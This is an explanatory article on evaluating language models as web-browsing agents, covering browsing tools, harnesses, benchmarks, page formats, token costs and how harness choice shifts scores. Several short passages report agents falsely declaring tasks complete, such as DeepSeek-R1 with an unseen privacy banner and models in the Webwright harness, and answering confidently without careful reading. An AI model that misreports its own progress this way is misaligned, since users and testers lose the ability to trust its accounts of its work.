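# Evaluating language models as web-browsing agents: the browsing tool, the shared harness and the live web

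## What a web-browsing evaluation consists of

A web-browsing evaluation measures how well a language model carries out tasks that need the web, such as finding a figure on a government site or changing an order in an online shop. A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text, so it cannot open a page by itself. The evaluator has to give it a browsing tool, which is a set of commands such as search, navigate and extract, and a harness, which is the program that carries out those commands and returns the results to the model.

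A web-browsing evaluation has five parts: a task with a rule for what counts as success, the model under test, a harness, the web that the model's commands reach, and a judge. The harness writes the model's prompt, runs its commands, controls how much of the earlier exchange it still receives, and stops the run. The web can be live, meaning the public internet as it stands at the time of the run, or fixed, meaning a stored set of pages or self-hosted sites that stays the same for every run. The judge, which can be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether the run succeeded.

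Researchers usually call the model and the harness together an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, divides the harness's work into six jobs: turning a page into something the model can take in, choosing what goes into the prompt, running the loop, executing commands, storing state, and checking or blocking actions. The model does none of these jobs, and a change in any of them can change the result. A score is therefore a result for the model and harness together, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

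### One run, step by step

A run is one attempt by one model, in one harness, at one task. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), for example, is a benchmark of 466 questions that people find easy but tedious, each with a single short answer. One of the easiest tasks is to find how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial of *H. pylori* in acne patients that ran from January to May 2018, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health; the answer is 90.

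A run on this question could go as follows. The harness sends the model a prompt with the question, a description of the available commands and the required answer format. GAIA's own prompt specifies a number without commas or units, in a fixed closing line. The model replies with a command, say a search for "H. pylori acne trial 2018". This reply is only a proposal, as Guo and colleagues point out, and nothing happens on the web until the harness checks it and carries it out. The harness then returns an observation listing page titles, addresses and snippets. The model picks the entry that looks like the trial's registry page and issues a navigate command, which returns the text of that page, perhaps cut to a maximum length. If the enrolment figure lies beyond the cut, the model has to request more of the page. Once it has the figure, it writes its final answer and the harness ends the run.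 The judge, here a short program, tidies up the answer's format and compares it with the stored answer.

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, put the same loop in two equations:

$$a_t = M(c_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = E(o_t, a_t)$$

The context $c_t$ holds the instruction and the observations and actions so far. The model $M$ uses it to produce the next action $a_t$, and the environment $E$ returns a new observation $o_{t+1}$. In practice, the harness keeps all of the model's earlier thoughts and actions but only the three latest observations, because too many old pages may confuse the model. It also stops every run after 15 steps, and failed commands count as steps.

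The second equation is slightly simplified, because what a site sends back depends on more than the last thing the model received. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separates the *state* of a website, which includes its databases, from the *observation*, the part that reaches the model. WebArena hosts its own sites, so the same command in the same state always leads to the same new state. This isn't guaranteed on the live web, where pages change between runs and some sites block automated visitors.

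### Finding a fact and completing an action

The clinical-trial question requires the model to find information, while other tasks require it to change something, such as by posting a question in a forum, deleting a spammer's reviews or placing an order. This difference matters most for grading.

When a task asks for a fact, the judge compares the model's answer with a stored reference answer. Zhou and colleagues use three rules: the answer must be identical to the reference, contain it, or have the same meaning according to a language model. The third rule allows "2h58min" to match "2 hour 58 minutes". None of these rules depends on how the model reached its answer.

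Placing an order in a shop produces no such answer to compare. For these tasks, Zhou and colleagues wrote programs that inspect the site itself, for instance its database, to check that the order exists. They can do this because they run the site. A tester who sends a model to a real shop has no access to the shop's database, so the judge has to work from screenshots and a log of the model's actions. For sites that the tester builds, *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides an answer that a judge can compare. The site computes a code from everything the model has done there, and the model reports the code at the end. Testers also have to decide which actions are acceptable on live sites. Mialon and colleagues left out uploading files, posting comments and booking meetings because they did not want to spam real websites.

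The two kinds of task also go wrong in different ways. Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *AssistantBench*, sorted the errors of two harnesses on fact-finding tasks. The most frequent were navigation errors, where the model took a wrong path or got stuck in a loop. They made up 60% of the errors in SeeAct, an existing harness, and 37% in SPA, which the team built by adding a plan and a memory to SeeAct. When models answered without web access, 85% of their errors were invented facts. In a purchase, by contrast, the model can find everything it needs and still fail, because one wrong entry in the basket or the shipping form makes all the later steps wrong, and some steps cannot be undone.

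Yuan and colleagues give that as the reason purchases and similar transactions were harder than information retrieval in their tests. Over 14 configurations of general models from 2025 and 2026, average accuracy was 48.3% on consumer transactions and 56.9% on retrieval. Retrieval was easier in nine of the ten configurations that gave the model screenshots together with a structured text version of each page, but transactions were easier in all four that gave it only the text version. Gemini 3 Pro appears in both groups, and which kind of task was harder for it depended on what the harness showed it. With screenshots it scored 79.4% on retrieval and 72.2% on transactions, and without them 57.5% and 61.7%. Perhaps the retrieval tasks in this set keep more of their facts in pictures.

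### Six benchmarks

A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a way of grading them, and six come up often in work on browsing. In GAIA, AssistantBench and BrowseComp, every task ends in a short answer. AssistantBench has 214 questions based on real needs, each of which takes a person at least several minutes of browsing, and the answers are spread across 258 websites. BrowseComp, which Wei and colleagues published in 2025, has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find and easy to check. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a later benchmark, BrowseComp's question writers started with a known fact and added conditions until only that fact fitted. They then confirmed that a few simple searches did not reveal the answer and that leading models of the time failed to find it, and they made the question harder if another person could solve it within ten minutes.

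The other three benchmarks test the model on particular websites. WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites modelled on an online shop, a discussion forum, a code repository and a shop's back office. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon and GitHub. Its makers considered only 22.3% of these tasks to have a stable answer, even in the short term. The rest are open-ended, have many valid answers or depend on current information such as air fares.

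Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, in *An Illusion of Progress?*. They doubted the results on WebVoyager, where developers had begun to report success rates near 90%. They built a deliberately simple agent that ran one Google search and clicked on a result. It solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's Operator, the best of the six full agents they tested in early 2025, reached 61% on the new benchmark. Some of the drop from 90% comes from harder tasks, and some from stricter grading, since human annotators checked every run.

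### From trained browsers to general models

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, was the first system of this kind to draw wide attention. It gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, quote a passage and stop. At each step the model saw only a written summary of the current state, so it lost anything the summary left out. When browsing ended, it wrote its answer from the passages it had quoted. GPT-3 could not use the browser without further training because it did not know the format of the commands. The team recorded about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser, trained the model on them, and then improved its answers with human preference ratings. Raters preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Any other model would also have needed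 training before it could use this harness.

A year later Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, got a model to browse without extra training. They put up to six worked examples in the prompt of Google's PaLM-540B, each showing a written thought, then a command, then an observation. The commands were search, lookup and finish, and the model could reach only Wikipedia. A thought has no effect on the web, but it stays in the context, where the model can build on it. Adding thoughts raised scores modestly, from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several passages, and from 58.9% to 60.9% on a fact-checking set. On HotpotQA, step-by-step reasoning with no web access did slightly better than either, at 29.4%. The pattern of thought, command and observation lasted, and the WebVoyager harness adopted it.

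General models have since learned tool calling. The harness describes its commands in the prompt, and the model answers with a structured call that a program can execute. Models are still trained to use tools, but now as part of their general training. The Jais Team, for example, trained the six Arabic-centred models of *Jais 3* (2026) to call tools, operate a terminal and search the web alongside their other tasks.

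Models trained specially for search still exist, but they no longer lead. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ran 830 BrowseComp questions on a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. With a plain keyword search engine, the search-trained model Search-R1 answered 3.86% correctly, while the general model GPT-5 answered 55.9%. The gap shows why testers turned to general models, but it doesn't measure the effect of search training, because the two models differ in many other ways.

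Testers can now easily swap one model for another. In *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) complained that every benchmark came with its own incompatible code. They put six benchmarks behind one interface and compared six models in a single harness, changing only the model.

### Where a difference can come from

A gap between two published scores can come from the search engine rather than the model. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a search engine that matches keywords and 70.1% with a newer kind that matches by meaning. The questions and the prompt were the same, and only the search engine changed.

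Smaller differences are harder to interpret. On Online-Mind2Web, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 40.0% with the Browser-Use harness and 36.7% with SeeAct. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so the gap is ten tasks, which may be due to the harness or to chance.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different setups. The WebVoyager evaluation in *Surfer 2* (2025) uses 590 of the 643 tasks, switches the ones that relied on Google to Bing, and replaces the original judge with a majority vote among three calls to a newer model. The Jais Team warn that the harness behind the BrowseComp scores they list differs from model to model, so the scores are not strictly comparable. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp, reports no score for one model because the model so often produced malformed commands or strings of junk characters. The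 fault seems to lie with the model, but a harness with a more forgiving command format might have obtained some usable answers.

When two models get different scores, it can be hard to tell which of the five parts caused the difference. *When Agents Fail* (2026) addresses part of this problem by running up to four models in each of four harnesses on the same tasks. This varies two of the five parts, the model and the harness, in a controlled way. In most published comparisons, more of the parts vary, and nobody controls them.

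## Giving a language model a browsing tool

The builder of a browsing tool must decide which commands to offer, what each command returns and how much of a page to return at a time. These choices affect a run's cost and outcome, and in some of the tests below they changed scores by more than ten percentage points.

### Search, navigate and extract

Search, navigate and extract all use the same loop, in which the model sends a command and receives an observation. The contents of the command and the observation depend on the action.

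To search, the model sends a query, and the harness passes it to a search engine and returns a short list of results. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), a system for answering research questions, each search returns five results, each with a document's identifier, its address, a score for how well the document matches the query, and a snippet.

The model opens a page by sending its address or the identifier of a search result. The harness can download the page or load it in a real browser, which also runs the page's scripts. A browser is slower, but many sites use scripts to fill in their content, and a plain download of such a site may contain almost no text. The fetch command in *HybridResearcher* returns the full text of one document, while other tools return only the first part of a page.

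To extract, the model requests part of a page, such as the lines around a certain word or the contents of one table. The harness searches the page it has already loaded and returns only that part.

Real tools divide this work in different ways. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, along with code for the browsing tool it had trained them with. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions two commands, search and open. The code's documentation, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, lists a third, find, as does *OpenAI GPT OSS*, a guide from You.com, whose search engine the tool uses by default. Open loads a page and returns the first part of its text, and find looks for a given phrase on the open page. The tool has no separate extract command because open and find do that job between them.

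The gpt-oss tool also stores the pages it has loaded, so the model can return to one without downloading it again. OpenAI therefore recommends a new browser instance for every request. A tester who kept one instance for a whole benchmark might give a model pages left over from an earlier run.

Three other interfaces are useful for comparison. Browser Use is an open-source library, and *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) lists its commands in full. BrowserGym, which Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues extended in 2024, is the shared interface for several benchmarks. The third is a harness from Microsoft Research and the University of Hong Kong, presented in *Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues). It gives the model a terminal for writing programs that control a browser.

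| | Search | Navigate | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss tool | search | open | open, find |
| Browser Use | search Google | go to an address, click, go back, switch tab | scroll, scroll to a phrase, have a second model extract the content |
| BrowserGym | operate a search engine's page | go to an address, click, type | none needed: a description of the page comes back after every action |
| Webwright | program code | program code | program code that prints the wanted part |

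### What the model receives

A harness can present the same page in several forms, and *TimeWarp* (2026) shows three of them for an early version of Wikipedia's home page. In HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page, a link appears as an element with an identifying number, the address it leads to and the text "HomePage". The accessibility tree omits the address and puts the link on a single line, with its number, the role "link", the name "HomePage" and a note that it is visible and clickable. A screenshot shows the link as a word in an image, and is the only one of the three that gives its position on the screen.

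A fourth format is cleaned text, which keeps the readable words and drops the code. It suits questions with factual answers. It is of little use for filling in forms, because the model has no element numbers to specify where to click or type.

Browsers build the accessibility tree for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It's far shorter than the page's HTML. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a weight in kilograms takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. But the tree depends on labels that the site's developers write, and many sites lack some of them. An unlabelled button may appear in the tree as a button with no name, so *Building Browser Agents* recommends combining the tree with screenshots.

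Harnesses usually also filter the tree, which can remove useful information. BrowserGym drops elements that have no properties of their own, even when they group other elements. *Region4Web* (2026) points out that this leaves related items in one flat list. On a shop's results page, this could make it harder to tell which price belongs to which product. *Region4Web* keeps a grouping element if at least two of its branches contain something visible.

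Screenshots show what the text forms omit, such as pictures, colours and overlapping elements. BrowserGym can also draw each element's number on the screenshot, so that a model using the image can still specify which element to click.

In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) measured how much the form matters. They used 330 workplace tasks from the WorkArena benchmark, such as ordering items and sorting lists, and varied only how the harness presented the page. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models they tested, all at a high reasoning setting where there was a choice. Its last row gives the average input length in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

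| | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5 | 56.7 | 48.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.7 | 38.8 | no image input |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.4 | 27.6 | no image input |
| Input tokens (GPT-5.1) | 6,720 | 56,653 | 7,446 |

The stronger models did much better with HTML than with the tree, and the weaker ones did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads gpt-oss-120b by 5.7 points with the tree and by 28.2 with HTML. Gemini 2.5 Flash is slightly behind both gpt-oss models with the tree and well ahead of them with HTML. Even when every model gets the same observation, the choice of observation affects the size of the gap between two models and sometimes which one leads.

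Enomoto and colleagues examined the failed commands to find the reason. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b named many more elements that did not exist on the page, probably because the input was over eight times as long. The stronger models made fewer failed clicks on covered elements with HTML, and they may have avoided these clicks by using the styling information in it, which showed which element was on top. A harness that strips out the styling might not produce the same gain. Layout also mattered. When the team wrote the HTML with indentation instead of tags, its advantage over the tree for Gemini shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7.

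Adding a screenshot used only about 700 more tokens a step. It raised GPT-5.1's score by 3.9 points and Claude's by 1.2, but with 330 tasks, Claude's gain could easily be due to chance.

### Fitting long pages into the context

Many pages are too long to give to the model whole. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report accessibility trees of more than 100,000 tokens and raw HTML of more than 1,000,000. A harness can shorten pages in several ways, each of which loses different information.

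The simplest way to shorten a page is truncation, which keeps the beginning and drops the rest. The software that accompanies BrowserGym shortens the page from the bottom, or removes older steps from the history, until the prompt fits. It doesn't cut the end of the whole prompt, because that would usually remove instructions or worked examples.

With paging, the model receives one part of the page and can request the next. The gpt-oss tool might return the first 50 lines of a page and then 20 more each time the model scrolls. The model can read the whole page this way, but each further part requires another call, and the model has to judge from the first part whether the rest is worth reading.

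Find-in-page takes the model directly to the relevant lines if it searches for words they contain. If the tool matches only exact phrases, a search for "enrolled" finds nothing on a page that gives the number of "participants" instead. The model may then treat the page as having no answer.

A second language model can also read the page and pass on only what seems relevant. In the Browser Use library's command for this, the main model supplies a goal and another model extracts the matching content. This saves a lot of context, but the main model never receives the page itself, so it can't detect omissions or mistakes in the extract. The score then depends on both models, so a tester who swaps the main one should leave the other unchanged.

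Another option is to split documents into passages beforehand, so that a search returns the best-matching passage from anywhere in a document instead of the document's beginning. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) compared the two approaches on BrowseComp-Plus questions with two agents. Both agents answered more questions correctly with passages than with documents cut to 512 tokens, with every search method except one, which its developers had trained on much longer documents. The agents also searched more often with passages because each result took up less room.

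Old pages also take up space in the model's context. Enomoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 its nine previous observations, either in full or as a record of what changed between steps. The full observations took 39,011 input tokens, and the record of changes took 13,670. The success rate was 58.8% with either format and 55.8% with no history. Webwright's harness condenses the entire history into one summary every 20 steps.

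### What fifty searches cost

The effect of these choices grows with the number of searches. Chen and colleagues, who made BrowseComp-Plus, return five results per search and cut each one to its first 512 tokens, so a search adds

$$5 \times 512 = 2{,}560 \text{ tokens}$$

to the context. The average document in their collection has 5,179 words. With the usual rule of thumb of four tokens to three English words, that is about 6,900 tokens, so five whole documents would add about 34,500 tokens, more than 13 times as much.

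In their tests, GPT-5 made 22 to 23 searches per question on average and Claude Sonnet 4 made 9 to 10. Fifty searches is therefore a lot for 2025 models, but newer harnesses leave room for many more. *HybridResearcher*, for example, allows up to 300 turns. The table shows how much text fifty searches bring in, excluding the question and the model's own output.

| What comes back | Per search | After 50 searches |
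|---|---|---|
| Five results cut to 512 tokens | 2,560 | 128,000 |
| The same, plus ten whole documents over the entire run | 2,560, plus 6,900 for each document | 197,000 |
| Five whole documents | 34,500 | 1,725,000 |

The gpt-oss models can hold 131,072 tokens of context. Fifty searches with short results would almost fill it. If each search returned whole documents, the fourth would exceed it, and even a model with a million-token context would run out of room after 28 searches.

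The bill is larger than the table suggests, because the harness sends the earlier results again with every call. If each search adds $r$ tokens and nothing is removed, the model has processed

$$r + 2r + \dots + nr = \frac{r\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens of search results after $n$ searches. For short results and fifty searches, this comes to about 3.3 million. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens in April 2026, according to Lu and colleagues, so the search results alone would cost about $16 for one question. Providers often charge less for text that they have recently processed and stored. The discount is roughly 90% at Anthropic, as Arrufat notes in *How should we benchmark Lightpanda for AI agents?*, and it would bring the cost down to a little over $2.

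Shortening search results saves money but hides some answers. Chen and colleagues found that for 86.5% of their 830 questions, at least one document contained the correct answer within its first 512 tokens, where the results were cut off. For the other 112 or so, no search result could show the answer, however good the query. A model could get these right only by remembering the answer or working it out from other clues.

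The true loss is probably larger, because the 86.5% covers only the final answer and not the facts that lead to it, and each question needs about six documents as evidence on average. Cutting documents short is a particular problem for counting questions. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question is how many publications an author has, and the evidence is a web page that lists them. If the harness cuts the list halfway, the model can count the visible entries correctly and still give the wrong number. Unless the harness marks the cut, the model has no sign that anything is missing.

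A command that opens a whole document solves this, as long as the model uses it. In a run of fifty short searches, opening ten whole documents increases the amount of text by about half, far less than returning every document in full would. *HybridResearcher* in effect uses this design, with short results for choosing documents and a separate fetch for reading them.

### Few commands, many commands, or code

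Each interface described so far gives the model a few general commands, many specialised ones, or the ability to write programs.

The gpt-oss tool and *HybridResearcher* each have three commands, though one of *HybridResearcher*'s only submits the answer. A tool with so few commands takes up little of the prompt and leaves few opportunities for malformed commands. It is also easy to reproduce, because the same search and fetch commands can run on the live web or on a stored collection. But the model can't press a button or fill in a form, so this design suits benchmarks whose tasks end in a short answer, such as BrowseComp, but not tasks such as placing an order.

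Browser Use has 24 commands, including ones for drop-down menus, tabs and dragging. At each step, the model receives its task and previous steps, the current address, the open tabs and a numbered list of page elements, plus a numbered screenshot if it accepts images. It replies with an assessment of its last step, a memory note, its next goal and one or more actions. Specialised commands give the harness more control, because it can check each one before it runs, leave out any that a benchmark doesn't need, and return a precise error message when one fails. But they also give the model more commands to choose between. Browser Use has four ways to click an element, which identify it by its number, its visible text or one of two kinds of technical description of its place in the code.

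A tool that can operate any page may still be poor at finding facts. In late 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran six models on AssistantBench with BrowserGym's general commands. The best scored 6.9%, while the top score on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time was 27%. They attributed the gap to their agent not being built for information retrieval. The leaderboard agents also differed in other ways, so the commands may account for only part of the gap.

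BrowserGym also supports the third design. Every action in it runs as Python code that uses Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from a program. To vote for a forum post, a model can use a ready-made command that clicks element 169, or it can write code that finds the post by its text and clicks the button inside it. Writing code is more flexible, but it requires some knowledge of how the page is built and means running code that nobody has checked. BrowserGym therefore lets testers restrict the model to a list of safe commands.

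In Webwright, the model can act only by writing code. The harness has about 1,000 lines and a single loop, in which the model writes a terminal command and the harness runs it and returns the printed output, error messages or screenshots. In one step, a program can fill in a whole form, repeat an action for twenty dates, or open several browsers at once. It can also print just one table cell, which solves much of the problem of long pages. A finished program can be saved and reused for similar tasks.

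On Odysseys, a benchmark of 200 long tasks that run across several websites, Lu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored 60.1% in Webwright and 33.5% in a conventional setup. On Online-Mind2Web, an automated judge passed 86.7% of GPT-5.4's Webwright runs and 84.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's. But Webwright also summarises the history and makes the model check its work before it finishes, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain on Odysseys comes from writing code.

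This design also has drawbacks for testers. It rewards skill at programming as well as browsing, so a model that writes poor code will look bad at browsing. Step limits are harder to interpret, because one step in Webwright can contain dozens of clicks. Some pages are hard to control with a program, and Lu and colleagues expect agents to fall back on clicking, typing and scrolling there, because these work on any page a person can use.

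Some products combine the designs. In the documentation for its Hermes agent, Nous Research recommends the search and extract commands for simple lookups, because they are faster and cheaper, and a browser for pages that require clicking or filling in forms. The browser command takes a block of Python and returns whatever the code prints. Open tabs and cookies persist between calls, but variables are lost.

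### Changing only the commands

To measure how much the set of commands matters, a tester has to change only the commands. Arrufat, an engineer at Lightpanda, which makes a text-only browser for AI agents, published a test of the company's own product that comes close to this. Every run used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The tasks were 33 from AssistantBench and the 53 easiest-level questions in one GAIA set.

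Arrufat connected the model to four combinations of a command set and a browser engine, the software that loads pages. One command set was Lightpanda's own. Another, agent-browser, was a server with 13 commands, and the third, browser-use, was a version of the Browser Use library with 11. The numbers of correct tasks in brackets are calculated from the published shares.

| Commands | Engine | AssistantBench | GAIA, level 1 |
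|---|---|---|---|
| Lightpanda's own | Lightpanda | 0.424 (14 of 33) | 0.755 (40 of 53) |
| agent-browser | Lightpanda | 0.606 (20 of 33) | 0.887 (47 of 53) |
| agent-browser | Chrome | 0.45 (15 of 33) | 0.83 (44 of 53) |
| browser-use | Chrome | 0.42 (14 of 33) | 0.43 (23 of 53) |

The first two rows differ only in the commands. Replacing Lightpanda's own set with agent-browser raised the score by 18 points on AssistantBench and 13 on GAIA. Arrufat concludes from this that the commands matter more than the engine, but the second and third rows, which differ only in the engine, are about 16 points apart on AssistantBench. The commands made a difference of six tasks on that benchmark and the engine five. That one-task gap is far too small to rank the two effects, especially since Arrufat ran each combination only once and puts the noise at around ten points either way. GAIA gives the claim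 more support, with a difference of seven tasks for the commands and three for the engine, but these numbers are also small.

Lightpanda's command set is built into its engine and can't control Chrome, so nobody can check whether the commands would make the same difference with Chrome.

The test is more useful for showing how the commands changed the runs. Lightpanda's set has 24 commands, including one that returns the readable text of a whole page, often 10 to 30 kilobytes, which the model used for 34% of its calls. Agent-browser has no such command. It offers a compact accessibility tree, a command that finds elements by their role and one that fetches a single piece of data. With these, the model took more turns per AssistantBench task than with Lightpanda's commands (198 compared with 158), but each turn added fewer tokens (about 660 compared with 860) and took less time (4.8 seconds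 compared with 7.0). Seven runs reached the time limit, compared with eleven for Lightpanda. Part of agent-browser's higher score may therefore come from speed, and a longer limit might narrow the gap.

With the Lightpanda engine, an AssistantBench task cost $2.85 with agent-browser and $2.17 with the company's own commands. Agent-browser returned less text, but its extra turns added more to the cost than the shorter results saved.

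Lightpanda's set had no search command at the time, so the model had to open a search engine's page, read all of it and pick out the results. The company has since been working on a search command and on instructions for the model to check a page's structure first and then read only the relevant part. Two harnesses with identical commands can also differ in such instructions.

### Failures that the tool causes

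Some runs fail largely because the tool gives the model an incomplete or misleading picture of the page, rather than because the model reasons poorly. Pop-ups are a common example. In one BrowserGym run, the model tried to click a search button while a menu of suggestions covered it. The click failed, and the harness included the browser's error message in the next observation, so the model could try something else. If the harness had returned only the unchanged page, the model would have had to guess why the click failed.

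Anupam and colleagues studied pop-ups more closely. They collected 109 comparisons in which people submitted a task, watched two models attempt it with Browser Use and marked the steps that went wrong. Three problems stood out: pop-up banners, CAPTCHAs, and going straight to a website when a search would have been quicker. They then wrote 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which showed their agents a privacy banner. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the five models that could not process screenshots, never detected the banner but reported its tasks as complete more often than any other model.

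Anupam and colleagues interpret this as R1 failing to realise that the task was unfinished, which may be too harsh. A banner that covers the headlines in a screenshot doesn't necessarily remove them from the text that a harness takes from the page, so R1 may still have received them. The counts also come from another language model, o4-mini, which read the logs and was one of the five models tested. R1 came first in the users' votes on the original 109 tasks.

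A frame is a separate page inside a page, and sites often use one for a payment form, a map or a table. If the harness reads only the outer page, the text will lack the frame's content, even though it is visible on screen and in a screenshot. Browsers display PDFs in a viewer that may have no page elements for the harness to list, so the harness has to download the file and convert it to text. Tables and scanned pages often convert poorly.

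Sometimes a page doesn't load. Chen and colleagues tried to download the evidence for 1,142 BrowseComp questions and had to drop 137 questions because they couldn't get at least one of the pages. The model that searched for the evidence had made up some of the addresses, and other pages couldn't be downloaded automatically. A harness should report such a failure in plain words, because a model that receives an empty page may conclude that the site has nothing on the subject.

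A tool can also make it easy for a model to answer without reading much. In Arrufat's test, the model with browser-use answered 29 of the 33 AssistantBench tasks, the most of any combination, but only 14 answers were correct. On GAIA it was the fastest and by far the least accurate. More than half of its calls on AssistantBench opened a new page, and Arrufat concludes that it answered confidently without careful reading. That explanation fits the pattern, but the test didn't measure how much of each page the model used. Arrufat also switched off the library's own control loop, so the result is weak evidence of how Browser Use performs as people normally run it.

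Lu and colleagues had a related problem with Webwright: the model often declared a task finished when it was not. They now require the model to rerun its final program in an empty folder, save logs and screenshots, and use them to judge whether it succeeded. If it judges that it failed, the harness ignores the declaration and the run continues. Because the same model makes this judgement, the check can easily miss a misreading of the task from the first attempt.

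## How much of a score comes from the harness

Arrufat's test changed the commands for a single model, so it can't show whether another model would have gained as much. To find that out, a tester has to run several models in each of several harnesses. Researchers have published such comparisons since late 2025, mostly on coding, and their results differ on how much the harness matters.

### Splitting the variation into three parts

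Let $B(M,H)$ be the score of model $M$ in harness $H$ on a fixed set of tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, split the variance of these scores into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(B) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H\,B(M,H)\big]}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M\,B(M,H)\big]}_{\text{harness}} + \text{interaction}$$

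The model part is the variance of the models' average scores across all harnesses. The harness part is the variance of the harnesses' average scores across all models. The interaction is the remaining variance, which is zero if changing the harness shifts every model's score by the same number of points.

An invented case with two models and two harnesses shows how the parts behave.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
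|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 44 | 52 |
| Model B | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| Average | 56 | 50 | 53 |

Each model's average is 1 point from the overall average of 53, so the model part is $1^2 = 1$. Each harness's average is 3 points from the overall average, so the harness part is $3^2 = 9$. With no interaction, model A in harness 1 would score $53 - 1 + 3 = 55$. It actually scores 60, and the other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 5 points, so the interaction part is $5^2 = 25$. The three parts add up to 35, which is the variance of the four scores.

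The ranking also reverses between harnesses, with model A leading by 8 points in harness 1 and model B leading by 12 in harness 2. A tester who used only one harness would report a clear winner, although the two models' averages across both harnesses are only 2 points apart.

Zhang and colleagues also use two simpler measures. $HV(M)$ is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, and $MV(H)$ is the variance of the models' scores within one harness. In the invented case, HV is 64 for model A and 4 for model B, an average of 34, while MV averages 26. Both averages include the interaction, which is 25 ($34 = 9 + 25$ and $26 = 1 + 25$). A high HV can therefore mean that one harness is better than another, or that different models suit different harnesses.

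This makes percentages easy to misread. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, defines the harness share as the harness part plus the interaction, divided by the total. In the invented case that is 34 out of 35, or 97%. But the interaction depends on the model as much as on the harness, and counting it with the model part instead would make the model share 74%. *MedicalHarness* also separates a fourth part, the variation between repeated runs. When a study has only one run per combination, that variation is mixed into the other three parts.

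### Two harnesses on live websites

The best evidence from the live web comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which a team led from Princeton presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. The team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, testing nine models on nine benchmarks that cover web tasks, coding, scientific research and customer service. A shared system started the runs on hundreds of virtual machines, logged every model call and added up the costs. Each harness connects to this system through one small Python function, so a tester can change the harness without rewriting the benchmark.

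Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had scores from the same harness for four or more of the models on its list. On the other seven, anyone comparing four of these models had to use scores from different harnesses.

HAL ran Online-Mind2Web in two harnesses, Browser-Use and SeeAct. SeeAct works mainly from screenshots, while Browser-Use also lists the page's elements as text. HAL's pages *Browser-Use* and *SeeAct* have ten model settings in common. The table gives their success rates in percent and the cost of running all 300 tasks.

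| Model and reasoning setting | Browser-Use | SeeAct | Cost, Browser-Use | Cost, SeeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 36.7 | $1,577 | $246 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 39.3 | 36.7 | $1,610 | $326 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 39.3 | 30.3 | $1,152 | $368 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3 | 28.3 | $926 | $292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3 | 30.3 | $237 | $271 |
| GPT-5, medium | 32.0 | 42.3 | $736 | $171 |
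| o3, medium | 29.0 | 39.0 | $372 | $259 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0 | 26.7 | $9 | $5 |
| o4-mini, high | 20.0 | 32.0 | $298 | $229 |
| o4-mini, low | 18.3 | 31.7 | $201 | $162 |

The HAL team conclude that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models in SeeAct. All four Claude settings fit this pattern, but among the OpenAI models GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring 6 points higher in Browser-Use. It is the only OpenAI model in the table that doesn't reason at length before it answers. That difference can't fully explain which models do better in Browser-Use, because the Claude models did so even with reasoning switched on.

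GPT-5 comes first in SeeAct and sixth in Browser-Use. Of the 45 pairs of settings, 19 change order between the harnesses. For these twenty scores, the formula gives a model part of 21.5, a harness part of 0.4 and an interaction of 18.9. The harnesses have almost equal averages, 32.2% and 33.4%, but the choice between them affects the ranking a great deal because some models score higher in one harness and some in the other.

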